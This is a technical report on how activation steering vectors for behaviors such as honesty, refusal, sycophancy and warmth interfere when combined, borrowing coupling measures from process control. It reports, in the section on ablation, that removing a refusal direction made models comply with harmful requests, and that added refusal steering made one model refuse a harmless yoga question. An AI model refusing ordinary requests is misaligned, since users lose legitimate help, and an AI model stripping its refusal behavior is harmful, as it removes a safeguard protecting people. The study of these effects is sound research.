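# Interference when steering several behaviors of a language model at once

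## What does it mean for two steering interventions to interfere?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it or rewording its prompt. An engineer adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes as it produces each word, which can make its answers more cautious, for example, or less flattering. This often works well for a single behavior. Most practical uses call for several behaviors at once, though, and vectors that work alone can disturb one another when combined. Researchers call this interference, but they use the word for at least three different things, each of which needs its own measurement and fix.

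Suppose an operator wants an assistant that is honest, refuses harmful requests and avoids sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The operator has one vector for each behavior and has tested each alone. The effect of using all three together depends on how the operator applies them to the model.

### Activations and steering vectors

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds an update to it. One part of the update, attention, draws on earlier tokens, while the other part works on each token by itself. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a score, or logit,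 for every possible next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of this stream and that later layers read them out. A steering vector added to the stream also reaches every later layer, including parts of the network unrelated to the behavior the engineer wants to change.

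The standard way to compute a steering vector is to take a difference of means. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computes a refusal vector for each of 13 open-weight chat models by taking the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses more closely matched prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of, for example, the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the alternative, so they differ in only one token.

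A steering vector's name describes the examples used to build it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) builds its refusal vector from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, rather than from harmful and harmless prompts. Any other difference between the two sets also ends up in the vector. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built separate example sets for sycophancy and warmth, but they suspect that some examples carry both traits.

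To steer, the engineer replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the vector for behavior i and αᵢ is its steering strength. The operator in the example would choose positive strengths for honesty and refusal and a negative one for sycophancy. The vectors can all go in at one layer, as the formula has it, or each can go in at the layer where it works best. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, allow for both.

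Strengths are hard to compare across vectors and models. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found that at one layer of a small Llama model, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times the length of the shortest, so a strength of 1 changed the model's activations by very different amounts depending on the vector. Scaling every vector to length one removes this difference, but strengths remain hard to compare across models. Kang and colleagues used unit vectors and still tested strengths of 1 to 8 on Llama models and 10 to 80 on Qwen models.

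Ablation is the main alternative to addition. Here the engineer measures how far each activation extends along a direction and subtracts exactly that much. If r is the direction, scaled to length one, the update is

h′ = h − (r · h) r

If two activations extend 5 and 1 units along r, adding the direction with strength 3 moves them to 8 and 4, so the difference between them stays the same. Ablation sets both to 0. It has no adjustable strength and cannot make a behavior stronger, so it might suit the operator's wish for less flattery but not for more honesty.

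When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models complied with many harmful requests. Adding the direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. But the two operations are not exact opposites. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they point different ways. Adding any of them had much the same effect on behavior, whereas ablation left other components of refusal in place. This difference matters when comparing side effects across studies. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked five methods, of which two ablate and three add.

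### How a behavior gets a score

Claims about interference depend on behavior scores, which researchers obtain in several ways. The crudest is string matching. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Because that test does not measure whether the answer makes sense or is harmful, they added a second score from a classifier trained to detect harmful text.

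Multiple-choice questions give finer measurements. Ogasawara and colleagues report the share of questions on which the model prefers the answer that matches the behavior, and the average gap between the two answers' logits, which changes more smoothly. For free text, most recent work uses a judge, a second language model that rates each answer against a written description. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, had one judge rate every answer for 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4.

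How a behavior is measured can change the sign of a result. When Panickssery and colleagues added their sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B, the multiple-choice score fell from 0.63 to 0.60, but GPT-4 rated the model's free-text answers as more sycophantic. Judge models can also agree with each other and still differ from people. Ong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between their judge and one from another model family, but blind human ratings reproduced their judge's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviors.

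Honesty is the hardest of the operator's three goals to measure because no single test captures it. Siu and colleagues measure hallucination by having a model check answers for factual support, and measure misconceptions by asking the steered model to choose between a true statement and a plausible false one. A steering vector could improve one score without changing the other.

### Cross-effects

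A cross-effect is the change in one behavior's score when an engineer steers a different behavior. If the honesty vector makes the assistant refuse less often, that is a cross-effect of honesty on refusal. Measuring it takes only one vector and a score for the second behavior. Siu and colleagues call the same phenomenon entanglement and summarize it as the root-mean-square change over all the benchmarks outside the target. That summary discards the sign, which the engineer needs to distinguish harmful side effects from welcome ones, such as an honesty vector that also reduces flattery. Recording each effect separately, with its sign and per unit of steering strength, gives the gain matrix that process engineers use.

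Ogasawara and colleagues report a large cross-effect in Llama 2 7B. Subtracting the sycophancy vector cut the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, as intended, but also cut the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. In their example, a therapy assistant would have lost most of its warmth along with its flattery. Adding the warmth vector raised the warmth score only to 30.0.

The warmth vector was weak in both settings. Even by itself, it raised warmth only from 61.5 to 66.0, so the last number is not enough to show that the two vectors clash.

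### Interactions

An interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, define it as a failure of separate effects to combine additively, and they warn that the statistical term implies nothing about the underlying mechanism. Detecting it takes a two-by-two experiment, with neither vector, each vector alone, and both. Write y₀₀ for the score with neither vector, y₁₀ and y₀₁ for the scores with one, and y₁₁ for the score with both. The interaction is then the contrast given by Weisstein, in *Interaction Effect*:

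y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

It is zero when the effects add up. The following honesty scores are invented for illustration:

| Invented honesty scores | Refusal vector off | Refusal vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty vector off | 60 | 50 |
| Honesty vector on | 75 | 55 |

The honesty vector alone adds 15 points. The refusal vector alone lowers the score by 10 points, which is its cross-effect. If the effects were additive, both together would give 60 + 15 − 10 = 65. The actual score is 55, and the contrast is 55 − 75 − 50 + 60 = −10. The honesty vector adds 15 points when the refusal vector is off and only 5 when it is on.

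The same arithmetic applied to the warmth scores from Ogasawara and colleagues gives 30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5 = −1.0. They describe these traits as interfering, which is true in the everyday sense, but on warmth the interference is almost entirely a cross-effect of 35 points. The contrast for the sycophancy score is 6.0, which is harder to judge because the published table gives no error margins. A contrast combines four measurements, so if they are independent and equally noisy, its standard error is twice that of a single score, and detecting a small interaction takes many test prompts.

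An experiment that steers one behavior at a time cannot reveal an interaction, however many scores it records. The large surveys by Siu and colleagues and by Ong and colleagues are designed this way, so they measure cross-effects but not interactions.

Interactions also depend on the scale of the score. Panickssery and colleagues tested steering vectors and system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) in a two-by-two experiment. For "myopic reward", a preference for immediate payoffs, the average probability of the matching answer in Llama 2 13B was 0.49 with neither, 0.66 with the vector, 0.81 with the prompt and 0.94 with both. The contrast is −0.04, so the two seem to interfere slightly. When the same four averages are converted to log-odds, a scale without a ceiling at 1, the contrast is about +0.6, so they seem to help each other. Both results are valid, but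 a score near its maximum has little room to rise, which alone can produce an interaction on the probability scale.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some rescaling of the outcome makes the effects additive. A reversal, where a vector raises a score in one setting and lowers it in another, is not removable, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can make the effects additive. The same experiment may have produced a reversal. The refusal vector raised the refusal score from 0.78 to 0.86 without a system prompt, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92 under a prompt that already called for refusal. With 50 test questions, a drop of 0.03 could easily be noise. A confirmed reversal would be a much more serious problem for the operator than a removable interaction.

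### Shared damage

The remaining kind of interference has little to do with any particular pair of behaviors. Push an activation far enough in almost any direction and the text deteriorates into repetition or nonsense. Panickssery and colleagues saw this with single vectors and limited their strengths accordingly. Several vectors reach the limit sooner because their lengths combine. For two vectors of length one at an angle θ, the squared length of the total push is

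α₁² + α₂² + 2α₁α₂ cos θ

Two steering vectors, each applied at strength 1, add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they are at right angles and close to 2 if they point in nearly the same direction. An operator can therefore test each vector at a safe strength and still get broken text when combining them.

Researchers guard against this with a separate check on quality. Ghasemi and colleagues have a judge rate coherence from 0 to 100, apart from the trait scores. Siu and colleagues, in their default setup, discard any setting that shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. The check has to be separate because a damaged model can appear to have been steered successfully. Gibberish contains no flattery and no "I'm sorry", so a careless scoring rule would count it as less sycophancy and fewer refusals.

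Capping the steering strength can also mislead. For the plain-addition baseline, Ghasemi and colleagues search for the largest strength at which the model's output stays coherent for each combination of vectors. If a behavior moves less in a combination than it did alone, the cap may simply have lowered its vector's strength. An engineer can't learn how the vectors interact by comparing two runs at different strengths.

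Intact capability does not rule out cross-effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examined a variant in which engineers add sycophancy or hallucination vectors during fine-tuning and remove them afterwards. Earlier validations had tested only on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, where accuracy held up. Tang and colleagues found that refusal behavior changed anyway, by an amount that depended on the trait.

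### What the operator can do about each

A pure cross-effect is a bookkeeping problem. Let a be the honesty strength and b the refusal strength, and suppose for a moment that the invented scores were additive, so that honesty = 60 + 15a − 10b. Each unit of refusal strength then costs 10 points, and two-thirds of a unit of extra honesty strength buys them back, wherever the other settings stand. To hold honesty at 75 with the refusal vector fully on, the operator sets a to about 1.7. (The extra honesty strength may shift the refusal score in turn, so in practice the operator has to solve for both strengths together.)

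With the interaction, the formula becomes honesty = 60 + 15a − 10b − 10ab, and the increase in a needed to offset each unit increase in b is not constant. Holding honesty at 75 takes a = 2 at b = 0.5 and a = 5 at b = 1. At b = 1.5 the honesty vector has no effect, and at higher values of b it lowers honesty. Four measurements are not enough to show that the formula holds so far outside the tested range, which is another reason to measure at the settings one intends to use.

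Shared damage then limits which of these solutions are available. If the text becomes incoherent once the honesty strength passes 3, the additive assistant can still reach 75 on honesty with the refusal vector fully on. With the interacting assistant, the operator has to accept less honesty or a weaker refusal vector.

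## How do process engineers measure coupling between controls?

An operator who wants honesty and refusal at set levels has to solve for the two steering strengths together, because each may change both scores. Process engineers face the same problem with valves and gauges. On a distillation column, for example, changing one flow alters the purity of both the top and bottom products. Engineers have several measures of this coupling, and nearly all of them start from one table of numbers.

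Process engineers often call coupling "interaction", but they use the word more loosely than statisticians do. For a process engineer, two controls interact if each affects the other's output, even when the effects simply add. "Coupling" is a less confusing word for this.

### A blending tank and its gain matrix

A standard teaching example is a tank that mixes a stream of sugar with a stream of water to make a soft drink. The inputs are the sugar flow u₁ and the water flow u₂, and the outputs are the total flow y₁ and the sugar fraction y₂. In Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control*, the tank normally receives 0.4 kg/s of sugar and 1.6 kg/s of water, so it delivers 2 kg/s with a sugar fraction of 0.2. All four variables are measured as changes from these normal values.

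An extra kilogram per second of either stream raises the total flow by the same amount. A mass balance gives the effect on the sugar fraction. Near the normal values, adding sugar raises the fraction at a rate of (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4 per kg/s, and adding water lowers it at a rate of 0.2/2 = 0.1 per kg/s.

| Change in output | Per kg/s of sugar | Per kg/s of water |
|---|---|---|
| Total flow (kg/s) | 1 | 1 |
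| Sugar fraction | 0.4 | −0.1 |

This table is the steady-state gain matrix G. Its entry gᵢⱼ is the change in output i per unit change in input j, after the plant has settled and with the other inputs fixed. Written row by row, G = [1, 1; 0.4, −0.1]. For any small change u in the inputs, the outputs change by y = Gu.

When there is no convenient formula, engineers fill in the table by experiment. Skogestad's lecture slides, *Decentralized control*, give the example of a distillation column. Raising the reflux (the liquid returning to the top of the column) from 1.0 to 1.1 moves the top composition from 0.95 to 0.97 and the bottom composition from 0.02 to 0.03. Dividing these changes by the step of 0.1 gives gains of 0.2 and 0.1. A second test, on the vapor rising from the bottom, gives a gain of −0.1 for each composition. Each input needs only one test, regardless of the number of outputs.

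Multiplying by G assumes that effects add, so a gain matrix cannot represent an interaction in the statistical sense. The tank has such an interaction. Doubling the sugar flow raises the sugar fraction from 0.2 to 0.333, and doubling the water flow lowers it to 0.111. Adding the two changes predicts a fraction of 0.244 when both flows double, but the actual fraction stays at 0.2. If each flow rises by only 10%, the error shrinks from 0.044 to less than 0.001. G and the measures that engineers compute from it are therefore reliable for small changes around one operating point.

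### Bristol's relative gain

The simplest way to run the tank is to give each output its own controller, which measures that output and adjusts one input until the output is on target. Engineers call this arrangement a loop. The loop is closed when the controller is running and open when it is off and the input stays fixed. Engineers have to choose which input controls which output.

Bristol (1966), in *On a new measure of interaction for multivariable process control*, proposed measuring coupling by comparing two gains for a given input and output. The first is the ordinary gain gᵢⱼ, with the other inputs fixed. The second is the gain when controllers adjust the other inputs to hold all the other outputs constant. The relative gain λᵢⱼ is the first gain divided by the second.

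With the water flow fixed, an extra kilogram of sugar adds one kilogram to the total flow. If a second controller uses the water valve to keep the sugar fraction at 0.2, each extra kilogram of sugar requires four more kilograms of water, so the total rises by five. The relative gain between sugar and total flow is therefore 1/5, or 0.2. For water, it is 1/1.25, or 0.8, because each extra kilogram of water requires only a quarter of a kilogram of sugar.

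The algebra for any plant with two inputs and two outputs is short. Holding y₂ at zero requires u₂ = −(g₂₁/g₂₂)u₁. Putting that into the equation for y₁ gives

y₁ = (g₁₁ − g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂) u₁

and dividing g₁₁ by the bracket gives the relative gain:

λ₁₁ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂))

For larger plants, the inverse matrix does this work. Since u = G⁻¹y, the entry of G⁻¹ in row j and column i is the amount by which input j must change to move output i by one unit while every other output stays put. Its reciprocal is the second gain in Bristol's ratio. The relative gain is therefore λᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ[G⁻¹]ⱼᵢ, and the full relative gain array (RGA) is

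Λ = G × (G⁻¹)ᵀ

where × means multiplying entry by entry and T means swapping rows and columns. For the tank, G⁻¹ = [0.2, 2; 0.8, −2] and Λ = [0.2, 0.8; 0.8, 0.2].

Every row and column of the array sums to 1, so in the two-by-two case one entry determines the other three. In the tank, that entry is the sugar fraction. By this measure, water, the larger stream, should control the total flow, and sugar should control the sweetness. For a syrup that was 70% sugar, the pairing would be reversed.

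Changing the units of a control or an output does not change the array. If engineers measure sugar in grams instead of kilograms, both gains in the ratio shrink by a factor of 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. This is useful when the outputs have no common unit, such as kilograms per second and a fraction, or a refusal rate and a judge's rating of honesty.

### Reading the array

A relative gain of 1 means that an input has the same effect on its output whether the other loops are open or closed. Between 0 and 1, closing the other loops amplifies the effect. Skogestad and Postlethwaite simulated a plant in which the chosen input-output pairs had relative gains of 0.17. Closing both loops made each gain about six times larger, so controllers tuned for the original gains overcorrected and the outputs oscillated. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter, identifies 0.5 as the worst value in this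 range, where swapping the two inputs brings no improvement. Below 0.5, the engineer should swap them.

When the relative gain is above 1, the other loops reduce the input's effect. The distillation column from the slides has a relative gain of 2 for reflux and top composition, so holding the bottom composition constant halves the effect of reflux on top composition. According to *Interaction*, a decoupler (a fixed rule for mixing the inputs) can improve control significantly when the relative gain is outside the range 0.67 to 1.5. Skogestad and Postlethwaite regard plants with relative gains of 5 to 10 or more as fundamentally difficult to control.

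A negative relative gain means that an input's effect on its output changes direction when the other controllers hold their outputs constant. The chapter gives the example G = [1, 2; 1, 1], for which λ₁₁ = −1. With the second loop open, the gain from the first input to the first output is 1. If the second controller sets its input to −k times its output, this gain becomes (1 − k)/(1 + k). The gain is zero at k = 1 and negative for larger k, so a controller that raises the first input to raise the first output lowers it instead.

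Most industrial controllers have integral action, so they keep adjusting the input for as long as any error remains. If the sign of the input's effect is reversed, these adjustments make the error grow. For stable plants under such control, a pair with a negative relative gain guarantees at least one of three faults: the whole system is unstable, the pair's own loop is unstable by itself, or the system becomes unstable when someone switches that loop off.

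Engineers are usually advised to choose pairs with relative gains close to 1, but this rule of thumb can fail. *Simple Frequency-dependent Tools for Control System Analysis, Structure Selection and Design* (Hovd and Skogestad, 1992) gives a counterexample with three inputs and three outputs, whose relative gain array is [1, 5, −5; −5, 1, 5; 5, −5, 1]. The rule favors the diagonal pairs, whose relative gains are all 1. With standard tuning, each diagonal loop was stable by itself, but the three together were unstable until the controller gains were cut by a factor of 125. Pairing on the 5s allowed a response about five times faster. The large off-diagonal entries are a sign of this problem, so an engineer has to check the whole array, not just the chosen pairs.

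A plant's gains depend on how fast its inputs move, so the measured coupling can also change with speed. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a pressurized vessel whose steady-state array suggests no coupling. At intermediate speeds, the relative gains of the obvious pairs drop to about 0.25, and the opposite pairing works better if the measurements are delayed by five seconds or more. The array at the speed where the controllers operate usually matters more than the steady-state array.

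Bristol's relative gain array became popular in industry before it had much theoretical support. Grosdidier (1986), in *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control*, then rigorously linked it to stability and to robustness against errors in the process model. Engineers still use it. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applies it to the high-temperature section of a cement plant, and *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tuning controllers, recommends it as a first check because it requires only steady-state gains.

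### Two controls that do almost the same thing

Large relative gains appear when two inputs have nearly the same effect. Skogestad gives this example:

G = [1, 1; 0.9, 0.91]

Both inputs raise both outputs in almost the same proportion. The determinant is 1 × 0.91 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.01, so the relative gain λ₁₁ is 0.91/0.01 = 91, and the full array is [91, −90; −90, 91].

Suppose an engineer wants to raise the first output by one unit and leave the second alone. Using the inverse matrix, the engineer would change the first input by +91 and the second by −90, two large moves whose effects nearly cancel. If the first input is 1% stronger than the engineer thought, the outputs move by 1.91 and 0.82 instead of 1 and 0. Hovd and Skogestad show that, in general, when a controller relies on the inverse of G, the relative gains multiply any errors in the strengths of the inputs.

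Errors in G itself matter just as much. If g₂₁ rises from 0.9 to 0.91, a change of about 1.1%, the matrix becomes [1, 1; 0.91, 0.91], which is singular (it has no inverse). The two inputs then have identical effects on the outputs, so no combination of them can set the outputs independently.

The array shows how large an error in each entry of G would make G singular. For gᵢⱼ, that error is a fractional change of −1/λᵢⱼ, because the determinant is a sum of products and λᵢⱼ is the share of that sum that comes from products containing gᵢⱼ. In the example, the product containing g₂₁ contributes −0.9 to a determinant of 0.01, which is −90 times the total. Making g₂₁ larger by one part in 90 changes its contribution by −0.01, which reduces the determinant to zero.

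An engineer who measures the gains one at a time can get a relative gain with the wrong sign. If the true value of g₂₁ is 0.90 and an experiment gives 0.92, the determinant becomes −0.01 and the relative gain −91 instead of 91. The engineer would conclude that the inputs should be swapped. Hovd and Skogestad warn that separate measurements will most likely give meaningless results for such plants unless the engineer adds physical knowledge. They add that the real gains rarely change one at a time, since the same physics usually links them. That makes a sudden loss of control in the plant less likely, but it doesn't help with measurement noise.

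### The Niederlinski index

A related measure tests a complete choice of pairs at once. After arranging the matrix so that each output is in the same position as its chosen input, the engineer computes

NI = det(G) / (g₁₁g₂₂ … gₙₙ)

This is the Niederlinski index. If the index is negative for a stable plant with integral action in every loop, loops that are each stable alone will be unstable when they all run together.

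With two inputs and two outputs, the index adds no information to the relative gain because it equals 1/λ₁₁, as Hovd and Skogestad (1994) note in *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants*. In the blending tank, it is 5 if sugar controls the total flow and 1.25 if water does. With three or more inputs, the two measures can disagree. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give a four-by-four plant in which every chosen pair has a positive relative gain but the index is −18.65, so an engineer who checked only the signs of those gains would miss the problem.

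The index can also look safe when a relative gain is negative. In a three-by-three example from the same book, the index is 0.48, but the second pair has a relative gain of −2.5. If someone switches the second loop off, the index for the first and third loops is −1.2, so those two cannot run together without the second. Computing the index for every subset of loops catches both kinds of failure. The number of subsets doubles with each added loop, but the calculation is still small for a handful of controls.

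### Singular values and the condition number

Relative gains concern one input and one output at a time, while singular values describe how combinations of inputs affect the outputs. For two inputs, the combinations whose squares sum to 1 form a circle, which G maps to an ellipse. The singular values of G are the distances from the ellipse's center to its farthest and nearest points. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

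For G = [1, 1; 0.9, 0.91], the singular values are about 1.91 and 0.005, and the condition number is 364. Raising both inputs together easily raises both outputs. Raising one input and lowering the other by about the same amount moves the outputs apart only slightly. Unlike the relative gain, this calculation also shows which combination of outputs is hard to reach.

However, the condition number depends on units. For the same blending tank, it is 4.1 when sugar is measured as a fraction from 0 to 1 and 34 when sugar is measured as a percentage. A plant with G = [100, 0; 0, 1] has a condition number of 100 but no coupling, and a change of units reduces the number to 1. Skogestad and Postlethwaite therefore advise first dividing each input and output by its largest expected or desired value. They treat a small condition number as reassuring and a large one only as a reason to investigate.

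The RGA can help show how much of a large condition number comes from the choice of units. For a badly conditioned plant with two inputs and two outputs, the smallest condition number that any choice of units can produce is close to the sum of the absolute values in the array. In the near-singular example, this sum is 91 + 90 + 90 + 91 = 362, so units account for almost none of the condition number of 364.

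If the scaling is sensible, a large condition number can indicate a real problem even when the relative gains are modest. In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström analyze a scaled plant with three inputs and three outputs. Its relative gains all lie between −0.36 and 0.80, but its condition number is 166. The third input is weak, with gains of 0.02 or less, and the other two inputs move the first and second outputs in nearly the same proportion. They conclude that only two outputs can be controlled. Dropping the third input and either the first or second output reduces the condition number to about 1.5. The relative gains don't reveal this problem because they are independent of units and so can't show whether an input is strong enough.

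### One-way coupling

The RGA also misses coupling that runs in only one direction. Consider

G = [1, 0; 5, 1]

In a plant with two inputs and two outputs, suppose the second input affects only the second output, but the first input moves the second output five times as much as it moves the first. This is strong coupling, yet the relative gain array (RGA) is the identity matrix, [1, 0; 0, 1], the same as for two unconnected plants.

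This is because the off-diagonal gains enter the formula for λ₁₁ only as the product g₁₂g₂₁, and here g₁₂ is zero. When the second controller corrects the disturbance to its own output, it doesn't affect the first output, so the first input's gain stays the same. The same holds for any triangular matrix, meaning one with only zeros on one side of the diagonal. In such a plant, coupling cannot make stable loops unstable, but it can still push an output well off target. Skogestad and Postlethwaite found that with two equally fast loops, a change in the first output's target could disturb the second output by about 2.5 times the tolerable error. To keep the error within bounds, the first loop had to be about five times slower than the second.

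A relative gain array equal to the identity matrix does not prove that coupling is one-way. Hovd and Skogestad (1992) thought it did, once the rows and columns were suitably reordered, and concluded that the whole system would be stable if each loop was stable on its own. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook later corrected this with a four-by-four plant that has such an array but can be unstable even when every loop is stable on its own.

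To expose one-way coupling, Hovd and Skogestad proposed the performance relative gain array (PRGA), building on a steady-state matrix that Grosdidier had introduced in 1990:

Γ = diag(G) G⁻¹

where diag(G) keeps the diagonal entries of G and sets the rest to zero. This is ordinary matrix multiplication, so the entry γᵢⱼ equals gᵢᵢ[G⁻¹]ᵢⱼ. It is the push that input i must give its own output when output j rises by one unit and all the other outputs stay put. For the one-way plant, Γ = [1, 0; −5, 1]. The −5 means that the second input must cancel five units of disturbance for every unit by which the first output rises.

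The diagonal entries of the two arrays are always the same. The off-diagonal entries of the PRGA are harder to interpret because they depend on the units of the outputs, though not of the inputs. In the blending tank, with water controlling total flow and sugar controlling sweetness, the off-diagonal entries are −2 and 0.08 when sweetness is expressed as a fraction, and −0.02 and 8 when it is expressed as a percentage.

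Hovd and Skogestad consider this dependence reasonable, since performance depends on the size of the output errors. Someone therefore has to decide how large an error is acceptable. If the one-way plant's operators can tolerate an error five times larger in the second output than in the first, rescaling the outputs accordingly turns the −5 into −1.

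## Can those measures be applied to a language model?

These measures can mostly be applied to a language model, because they need only a table of gains, which an engineer can measure for a steered model in much the same way as for a distillation column. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied the relative gain array to steering vectors. A worked example with real scores shows that the array can look harmless even when one vector seriously damages another behavior.

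### Strengths as inputs, scores as outputs

Steering strengths replace valve positions, and behavior scores replace gauge readings. For an assistant steered for honesty and refusal, u₁ and u₂ are the honesty and refusal strengths, and y₁ and y₂ are the corresponding scores. The entry g₁₂ is the change in the honesty score per unit of refusal strength, so the off-diagonal entries of G are the cross-effects.

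Researchers already measure parts of this table under other names. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a behavior's steerability as the slope of the best-fit line of its score against steering strength, which is a diagonal entry of G. Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix is a full gain matrix with its rows and columns swapped. They generated four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths, fitted a line for each prompt, and averaged the slopes over up to 96 prompts.

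A gain matrix covers only additive effects. Including interactions takes a second-order expansion:

y(u) = y₀ + Gu + ½uᵀHu

Here y₀ is the unsteered score, and each behavior has its own matrix H. Written out for one score and two vectors, the formula is

y = y₀ + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + ½h₁₁u₁² + h₁₂u₁u₂ + ½h₂₂u₂²

The off-diagonal entry h₁₂ is the interaction. The diagonal entries describe curvature, which is how a vector's own effect grows or fades as its strength rises. The invented honesty formula from earlier, 60 + 15a − 10b − 10ab, has gains of 15 and −10, an interaction of −10, and no curvature.

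If the expansion is exact, h₁₂ at full strength equals the contrast from a two-by-two experiment. But that experiment can't separate a gain from its curvature, because each vector is either off or on at strength 1. For the first vector, it gives only the sum g₁ + ½h₁₁. Separating the two terms takes at least three strengths per vector.

The gains also depend on the starting strengths. At strengths u₁ and u₂, the gain of the first vector is g₁ + h₁₁u₁ + h₁₂u₂, so a gain matrix, and any relative gain computed from it, applies only at one pair of strengths.

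Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, came closest to fitting this expansion. They took 16 steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into more interpretable features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they switched each direction on or off at a fixed strength and recorded accuracy on 1,400 exam questions for 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations. They fitted models of accuracy to half of these combinations and tested them on the rest. Adding up the separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Adding a term for each pair of directions reduced this to 39%, so pairwise interactions mattered a great deal but did not explain all of the remaining variance.

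Exam accuracy may behave differently from an honesty or refusal score. In their other experiments, Ma and colleagues removed features that were already active and measured smoother quantities, such as the gap between two tokens' logits. The additive model then typically left only 1.5% to 8% of the variance unexplained, possibly because accuracy changes only when an answer flips, while these quantities change more smoothly. When they halved the removed contributions, the effects came closer to additive in eight of nine settings. The expansion predicts this, since halving every strength halves the first-order terms but cuts the second-order terms to a quarter.

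*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related matrix, the "steering Hessian", called M here. M contains the second derivatives of a behavioral loss with respect to the several thousand numbers in a steering vector, whereas H has only one row per steering strength. If two vectors v₁ and v₂ are added at the same layer, the chain rule gives their interaction on that loss as v₁ᵀMv₂. Azizi and colleagues found that the curvature in M differed between directions by factors of 50 to 3,727, so a small interaction for one pair of vectors is weak evidence about another pair.

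### Holding the other scores constant by hand

Bristol's second gain assumes that automatic controllers hold the other outputs constant. A steered model normally has no such controllers, but a person can hold those outputs constant by retuning the other steering strengths.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one unit of honesty strength raises honesty by 15 points and lowers refusal by 6, while one unit of refusal strength raises refusal by 20 points and lowers honesty by 10. The operator raises the honesty strength by one unit, then adds 0.3 units of refusal strength to restore the 6 points of refusal that were lost. This lowers honesty by 3 points, so the net gain is 12 points instead of 15. The relative gain is 15/12, or 1.25.

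The relative gain also predicts how tedious the retuning will be. If the operator wanted all 15 points, the first round leaves honesty 3 points short. Making up the 3 points disturbs refusal again, and correcting refusal leaves honesty 0.6 points short. Each round leaves a fifth of the previous error. For any two vectors, this fraction is

g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂) = 1 − 1/λ₁₁

With a relative gain of 2, each round halves the error. With the relative gain of 91 from the near-identical inputs described earlier, halving the error takes about 63 rounds. If the relative gain is below 0.5, including any negative value, the errors grow each round, and adjusting one strength at a time never reaches the targets. Solving for both strengths at once avoids this problem if the gains are accurate and the required strengths are available.

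### Sycophancy and warmth in Llama 2 7B

Ogasawara and colleagues published enough scores for sycophancy and warmth to fill in a gain matrix. The analysis below is original to this report. Let u₁ be the strength of steering against sycophancy and u₂ the strength of steering toward warmth.

If warmth included agreeing with the user, reducing sycophancy would automatically reduce warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to rule this out. They define warmth as the degree to which an answer leads the user to infer friendly, trustworthy intent. Each warmth question offers a very warm and a very cold version of an answer, written to keep the facts and level of agreement the same. The scores appear to be percentages of matching answers, although the metric is unlabeled in the results table.

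| Score | No steering | Against sycophancy | Toward warmth | Both, if additive | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 45.5 | 51.5 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 31.0 | 30.0 |

Subtracting the unsteered scores from the two single-vector columns gives

G = [−39, −0.5; −35, 4.5]

These are changes over a full step in strength, from 0 to 1, so curvature may make them differ from the local slopes.

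Steering against sycophancy lowers warmth by 35 points, but the warmth vector hardly moves the sycophancy score. The relative gain array cannot detect this one-way coupling. The relative gain λ₁₁ is 0.91 and the Niederlinski index is 1.10, so a process engineer who saw only these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the controls barely affect each other.

The performance relative gain array does show the coupling, with an entry of −0.82. For each point of sycophancy that the operator removes while holding warmth constant, the warmth vector has to add 0.82 points of warmth. Removing 39 points of sycophancy would therefore take about 32 points of warmth, but the warmth vector adds only 4.5 at full strength. Ogasawara and colleagues rescale strengths so that 1 marks the end of the range in which a vector works well, so the required strength of about 7 is not realistic. Within that range,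 the operator could cut sycophancy by only about 5.5 points before warmth began to fall.

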